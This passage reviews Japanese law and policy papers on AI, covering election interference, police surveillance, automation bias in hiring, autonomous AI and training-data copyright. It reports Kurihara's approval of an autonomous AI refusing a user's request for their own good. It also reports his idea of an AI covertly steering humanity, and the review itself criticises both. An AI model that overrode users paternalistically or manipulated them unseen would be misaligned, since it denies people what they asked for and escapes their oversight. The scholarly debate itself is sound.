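He then compares the American and European responses. The United States expelled Russian diplomats and, in January 2017, designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which let the federal government help local officials who asked. The EU concentrated on the platforms. In September 2018 companies including Facebook and Google agreed to follow a code of practice on disinformation, which covered areas such as political advertising and fake accounts. The EU's cybersecurity agency also recommended using AI to detect deceptive campaigns, with a person checking the output before anyone acts on it.

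Yuasa proposes that the state protect the "integrity" of elections from interference. An attack on integrity would justify regulation even if no individual could sue. The term comes partly from information security, where it means that data and processing are accurate and complete. Political scientists use it for the sound running of the whole electoral cycle, and Yuasa includes a limit on excessive influence by any one group. The obvious legal route for Japan would be to call interference a violation of the right to vote. Yuasa thinks this could work in theory but fits badly, because misleading posts don't stop anyone from voting, and it is unclear which right they violate or what a court could do for the people who read them.

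This solves the problem of the missing victim, but Yuasa doesn't say how much influence is excessive, and almost every successful campaign gives some group a lot of it. A government could use the same reasoning against a hostile newspaper. He sees the risk to free expression, and his proposals are modest. He suggests starting with co-regulation as the EU did, watching how it works in the 2019 European elections, and persuading voters to pay for the staff and equipment that secure elections need.

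Yuasa discusses AI mainly at the end of the paper. He expects services that use people's location history, friendships and tastes to match them with a party, and thinks some voters will simply follow the recommendation, which would give anyone tampering with elections even more power. He concludes that people who draw up AI laws and development principles can't ignore the effects on democracy. The ministry's study group had expected damage to democracy only in the last of its four stages. Yuasa's cases suggest that the damage began much earlier, with ordinary social media.

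On 18 December 2018, ten days before the issue came out, Yuasa gave a talk to the Conference's AI governance group. In his slides, *AIとセキュリティ：政治参加の観点から* (2018), he warned that AI standing between voters and the state could distort democracy, and that voters who rely on its judgment stop being active citizens. Hirano lists himself as the group's chair in *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025). If Yuasa's ideas affected the later guidelines, they more likely did so through the talk than through the article.

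### Surveillance and the later special issues

Umino's paper is the only one of the five that passed peer review. It is also the least related to the guidelines, which address developers and businesses, because it is about the police and other public authorities. Umino was an official at the ministry, and he states that his opinions have nothing to do with his employer.

His subject is Article 35(1) of the constitution, which protects homes, papers and belongings from search without a warrant. In March 2017 the Supreme Court ruled on police who had secretly attached GPS trackers to suspects' cars. It held that the article also covers a right not to have one's private sphere "invaded", but left the limits of that right unclear. If the problem was the device on the car, the police could follow people by other means, but if it was the information it collected, it is hard to say why street cameras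 are different.

Umino argues that protection should depend on the information collected, not on physical intrusion or the place of collection. He would protect the contents of a person's devices, private data that the authorities have to search for actively, and information that other articles of the constitution specifically protect. He would protect the private data only when its collection is extensive enough to reveal a large part of someone's life, goes against that person's will, and lacks a proper procedure such as a warrant.

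This handles mass tracking well. It seems to offer less protection to someone the police locate only once, at a clinic or a political meeting, because a single reading is not extensive, however much it reveals. AI is a background topic here, as one of the things that make large collections of data worth analysing.

The journal's next special issue, volume 3, number 1 in 2019, was titled AI/IoT時代のプライバシー・個人情報保護 ("privacy and personal data protection in the age of AI and the internet of things"). The internet of things means everyday objects with network connections, such as the trackers and cameras that worried Umino. The leaflet listed only these two special issues in November 2019, and both have AI in the title. The 2022 special issue, in volume 6, was about virtual spaces. It is unclear how much of that issue dealt with AI, or how many papers on AI appeared in volumes 4 and 5.

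## The AI papers since 2023

In 2023 the institute made AI the theme of a special issue again, after three years of special issues on the data economy, the pandemic and virtual spaces. Generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request, was by then widely used. The main papers from this period are by Hirano, Satoshi Kurihara and Tomoaki Watanabe, and they deal with hiring, autonomous AI and training data. The institute commissioned all three, so none was peer reviewed.

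### The special issue on creative AI

The theme of volume 7, number 1 was 創造的AIの進化とUGCエコノミーの発展 ("the evolution of creative AI and the growth of the UGC economy"). UGC, or user-generated content, is the pictures, videos and writing that ordinary people post online. In its call for papers, the institute cited AI that draws pictures from a written description and the growing number of places to publish them. It expected new problems now that companies and professionals no longer made and owned nearly all content.

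The institute planned five invited papers, by Takashi Uchiyama of Aoyama Gakuin University, Minoru Eto of Osaka University, Jiro Kokuryo and Fumio Shimpo of Keio University, and Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. It also asked for submissions by 3 July 2023, and only these submissions would go to reviewers. It aimed to publish around November.

Eto's paper is called *生成AIの発展と新たなコンテンツ経済圏* ("the development of generative AI and a new content economy"). Tomoaki Watanabe (2025), in *生成AIをめぐるデータガバナンス*, cites it among works that predict large changes in the cultural and creative industries. Watanabe explains that this prediction reversed a common view of the 2010s, that AI would take over routine work and leave creative work alone. Sudoh had expressed a similar view in the 2018 issue.

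### Hirano on hiring and two opposite mistakes

Hirano returned to the journal in March 2024 with *AIに不適合なアルゴリズム回避論*, whose official English title begins *Algorithm Aversion or Automation Bias in AI Hiring*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an AI's forecasts, decisions or recommendations too much, and it can persist even when an organisation has a person make the final decision. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer a human decision even when the AI's prediction is more accurate.

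Some scholars argue that algorithm aversion harms society. If software chose better employees, for example, managers who overruled it would hire worse ones. Hirano groups this argument with other criticisms of deference to human judgment and thinks it doesn't apply to AI.

Hirano begins with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 received a warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov distrusted it on instinct, and he was right. Hirano uses the case to explain "meaningful" human oversight, which requires someone who is able and willing to doubt the machine.

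Hirano's reasons for applying this to hiring are clearest in slides from March 2025 that cite the paper. One of his examples is a tool that predicted success at work for applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse in high school. Data mining can find such a correlation without evidence that either fact makes someone a better employee. Outside researchers can't check the finding because the vendor treats its method as a trade secret. Hirano therefore calls such tools inaccurate, opaque and unaccountable.

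This is a good reply to people worried about algorithm aversion, who assume the software is more accurate. That is hard to establish in hiring, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

Hirano also thinks that even an accurate AI tool would be a poor fit for decisions that require discretion, because AI handles context badly and can't use information that nobody has recorded. A machine can enforce a speed limit of 60 km/h, but a duty to drive safely requires judgment. He gives the example of a baseball game in which Shohei Ohtani reached 50 home runs and 50 stolen bases for the season. The pitcher then took longer than the permitted 15 seconds to throw to the next batter, and the umpire let it go, but an automated clock would have called a violation.

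He takes his warnings about what can go wrong from two American lawsuits:

- **Houston:** a school district dismissed or did not renew teachers who got the lowest scores from a commercial algorithm. The vendor kept the source code secret, so the teachers could not reproduce their scores or look for errors. By Hirano's account, the federal court treated this as a denial of due process. The case later settled.
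- **Michigan:** the state's unemployment agency used a system that automatically decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Hirano puts its error rate at 93%. An appeals court let the claimants' case against officials go ahead.

The lawsuits support Hirano's argument better than Petrov's case does. Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but if automation bias is as strong as Hirano believes, most people in Petrov's position would have passed the warning on. A person in the loop would then be weak protection, and it would be safer to keep AI out of some decisions altogether. Hirano knows about this problem. Six months before the paper came out, he gave a talk to the ministry's law study group on the limits of a human's right to make the final decision. His cases included the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

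Watanabe takes nearly the opposite view of AI in personnel decisions, though he doesn't name Hirano. He points out that a human manager is also a black box, with prejudices of their own and experience drawn from the same unequal workplaces. People may be warier of AI mostly because it is unfamiliar. He concedes that the caution could be justified if AI made the same discriminatory decision repeatedly. That possibility matters a lot in hiring because one vendor can sell the same tool to many employers. Applying to another company can get an applicant past one biased interviewer, but it may not help if both companies use the same biased software.

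Hirano draws ways to counter automation bias from the EU's draft AI Act, a White House blueprint and the ministry's detailed notes on its AI utilization principles. He also raised this risk with the people preparing Japan's AI Act, by submitting material on it as a member of the Cabinet Office's panel. The bill required the government to study cases in which "inappropriate" uses of AI had violated people's rights, and Hirano counts automated decisions of this kind among such uses. It is unclear whether he influenced the wording.

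### Kurihara on AI that has purposes

Kurihara, a Keio University professor, was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence when he wrote *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* (2024) for volume 8, number 1. He thinks the age of AI as a tool is ending, whereas Sudoh wanted students to learn to control AI as a tool.

Kurihara compares a chatbot to a Swiss army knife, which can do many things but needs a person to choose the blade. An autonomous general-purpose AI would be a knife that understood the situation and chose the blade itself. He argues that it would need a purpose to do so, because nothing can act on its own initiative without a reason to act. Living things have the purpose of staying alive. An AI's designer would give it an abstract purpose, such as keeping the house clean or helping with someone's work, and the AI would then work out more specific goals and decide when to pursue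 them.

People trust a tool because it works accurately, but Kurihara thinks they would trust an autonomous AI because they believed it was acting for their benefit, even when it refused a request. He gives the example of a child who asks for juice in a park in summer. A parent may say no for the sake of the child's health, while an AI built as a tool would fetch the juice.

He writes only briefly about loss of control. If an AI could rewrite its own purposes, he says, people might lose control of it completely, so they should be careful about how AI evolves. He adds that the first design will influence everything that comes later, but he doesn't say how a designer could prevent the rewriting. His design also creates a broader danger than the one he describes. An AI told to keep the house clean could choose a bad way of doing so, such as throwing out the family's papers, without changing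 its purpose.

His account of disinformation starts from human limits. People evolved to deal with physical objects, and can often tell from an object's appearance what they can do with it. They can see that a chair is for sitting on, and that an apple with a brown patch may be bad to eat. Information lacks these physical cues, so a sentence cut from a politician's speech carries few signs of where it came from or what the speaker meant. People now see too many such fragments to check them all.

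One remedy is Originator Profile, a scheme for showing who is behind a piece of online content. Kurihara thinks such schemes and watermarks will help to some extent, but he expects forgers to keep finding ways around them. Knowing the source also doesn't give people more time to read. He would like the internet to preserve other facts about each item, such as how fresh it is and how it spread. Personal AIs could then use these facts to choose what their owners see, aiming for variety as well as what the owners already like. People would have less to read, but they would depend on the AI's choices and would find it hard to notice a bad one without seeing the alternatives.

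Kurihara's larger hope is that people will let AI make decisions they can't make themselves. He argues that what is good for a society often conflicts with what is good for individuals, much as a surgeon has to kill some cells to save a patient. Politicians are individuals and find it hard to impose such losses. An autonomous AI could propose them without hesitating, and people might accept its proposals after years of seeing its advice on easier problems work out well. He calls this a free choice based on trust, and thinks AI will have to explain its reasons clearly to earn that trust.

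He then undermines this with a story from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King flies to what he thinks is the end of the world, then finds he never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara's only regret about the story is that the Buddha revealed himself. He imagines an AI that watches over humanity and quietly nudges it, while people believe they are solving their problems on their own. But people can't choose to trust an AI if they don't know it is steering them, and it can't explain decisions it conceals. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's principles on transparency and autonomy.

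Hirano and Kurihara differ most here. Kurihara expects people to learn to trust AI after it has given them good advice for a long time. That experience is also likely to make them stop checking the advice, which is the bias that worries Hirano.

### Ideas from nothing, and AI in mathematics

Kurihara also claims that AI can't create new ideas from nothing. He says humans can't either and only combine what they already know. In his view, creative people are those who can connect ideas that are further apart.

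His evidence is a 2020 project in which his team's AI generated plots and faces for a new manga, *Paidon*. The professional creators rejected the plots that the researchers had found coherent, because anyone could have thought of them, and built the manga on one that the researchers considered close to nonsense. This illustrates expert judgment well, but it comes from a single project. The AI supplied raw material and people made the connection, a division of labour that later systems changed.

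Mathematics is a useful check on the claim. Watanabe notes that by 2025 AI was scoring among the best on the problems of the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It has since solved famous open problems.

None of this refutes the claim about creating from nothing. No result could, because any proof uses earlier mathematics and Kurihara can always call it a combination. He also expected AI to become able to make the distant connections that creative people make. He thought AI would eventually overtake people in creative work and would probably make a Nobel-level discovery by 2050. Progress in mathematics suggests that such a discovery could come much sooner.

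He also claimed that advanced mathematical thinking is difficult for a Transformer, the type of neural network underlying ChatGPT, when it works alone. This is harder to judge, because the claim doesn't cover systems that add other components. But it was too cautious as a guide to what AI would soon be able to do.

### Watanabe on who should pay for training data

Watanabe, a professor at the International University of Japan, asks whether developers should be free to train AI on other people's work. Since an amendment in 2018, Japanese copyright law has largely allowed this without permission or payment, on the reasoning that training doesn't involve "enjoying" a work as a reader or viewer would. The law makes an exception for uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The paper is in volume 9, number 1 and cites news from September 2025, so the journal was still publishing after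 the last issue listed on J-STAGE.

Watanabe supports the rule because, if developers had to find every author and negotiate a fee, only rich companies could afford to build a model. He argues that free use lets universities and start-ups compete, which keeps prices down. When AI is cheap, many different people can try it on their own problems, and some will find uses the developers never thought of. He compares this to a European city that published the locations of its street trees. People with allergies used the data to plan walks and decide where to live. He adds that Japan benefits from models trained on Japanese text and images, because they suit Japanese users better.

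Watanabe is unusually open about how much this depends on things that could change.

| The case assumes that | It would weaken if |
|---|---|
| AI stays cheap and spreads widely | prices rose and fewer people could use it |
| developers keep competing | the biggest firms used their revenue to build a lead nobody could match |
| good models need a great deal of human work | models could learn well from AI output or much less data |
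| culture can adapt | artists stopped producing or publishing new work |
| relying on foreign AI is acceptable | dependence on a few foreign suppliers became a security risk |

Watanabe also considers military use and AI that escapes human control. He thinks Japan would achieve little by holding back alone, because the leading developers are elsewhere, and prefers that it keep developing AI while working for international limits. Kurihara asks researchers everywhere to be cautious, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but Watanabe gives much more weight to the competition. He admits that copyright law could not fix the problem if the international effort failed.

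Authors lose the most. Copyright protects a particular picture but mostly doesn't protect the artist's style. That mattered less when a customer who wanted the style had to buy a picture from the artist. An image generator can now supply the style without the artist, and Watanabe suspects that many customers only ever wanted the style. He opposes extending copyright to styles because artists have always learned from each other, and whole schools of art could then need permission to exist. Voice actors and translators face similar competition from systems trained on work like theirs.

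He sees a precedent in stock photography, where amateurs with digital cameras drove the price of a picture from hundreds of thousands of yen to tens of yen. Many professionals lost their livelihoods, and nobody changed copyright law to protect them. But he accepts that generative AI is different, because the law itself made this change possible. He also doubts that the legislators of 2018 would have written the same rule if they had foreseen ChatGPT.

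Watanabe's most useful contribution is an estimate of what it would cost to pay the people whose pictures are used to train image generators. Early generators learned from roughly 250 million to 2.3 billion pictures, so a developer making a single payment of 10 yen for each would owe about 2.5 to 25 billion yen. The American giants could pay that, but even mature Japanese start-ups raise only a few hundred million yen at a time on average. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the collection would still get only 10,000 yen, which could not replace the income from a career. Limiting payment to professionals might cut the bill to about 10 million yen, but somebody would have to identify them, and the total would be far too small to compensate them.

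The calculation is persuasive against a flat fee per picture but weaker against a levy on revenue, which would cost a start-up almost nothing until it had sales. Watanabe mentions a Japanese service that pays contributors 1 to 3 yen when their pictures strongly influence a generated image, so he knows that payments can be tied to use. He doesn't estimate how much a wider scheme of that kind would raise.

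Watanabe would rather help everyone who loses work, whatever the cause, mainly through retraining, partly because predictions about who will lose work are unreliable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would replace radiologists within five or ten years, but Watanabe notes that there is now a shortage of them. He acknowledges that some people will manage to retrain and others won't. Retraining also does nothing for artists who object to the use of their work without consent.

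An opt-out, which the EU provides, would answer that objection more directly. Watanabe worries that it would make data harder to use, but says there is too little evidence to tell how far it would keep artists motivated. He is more hopeful about CC Signals, a draft scheme from Creative Commons, the organisation known for its free licences. Under the scheme, a site holding a large collection could attach a machine-readable request asking developers for something in return, such as releasing the resulting model as open source. The request would have no legal force. Small developers would be able to comply, and those that ignored it might lose customers. But CC Signals would put its requests in the file that websites use to tell automated collectors to stay away, and some AI companies already disregard that file.
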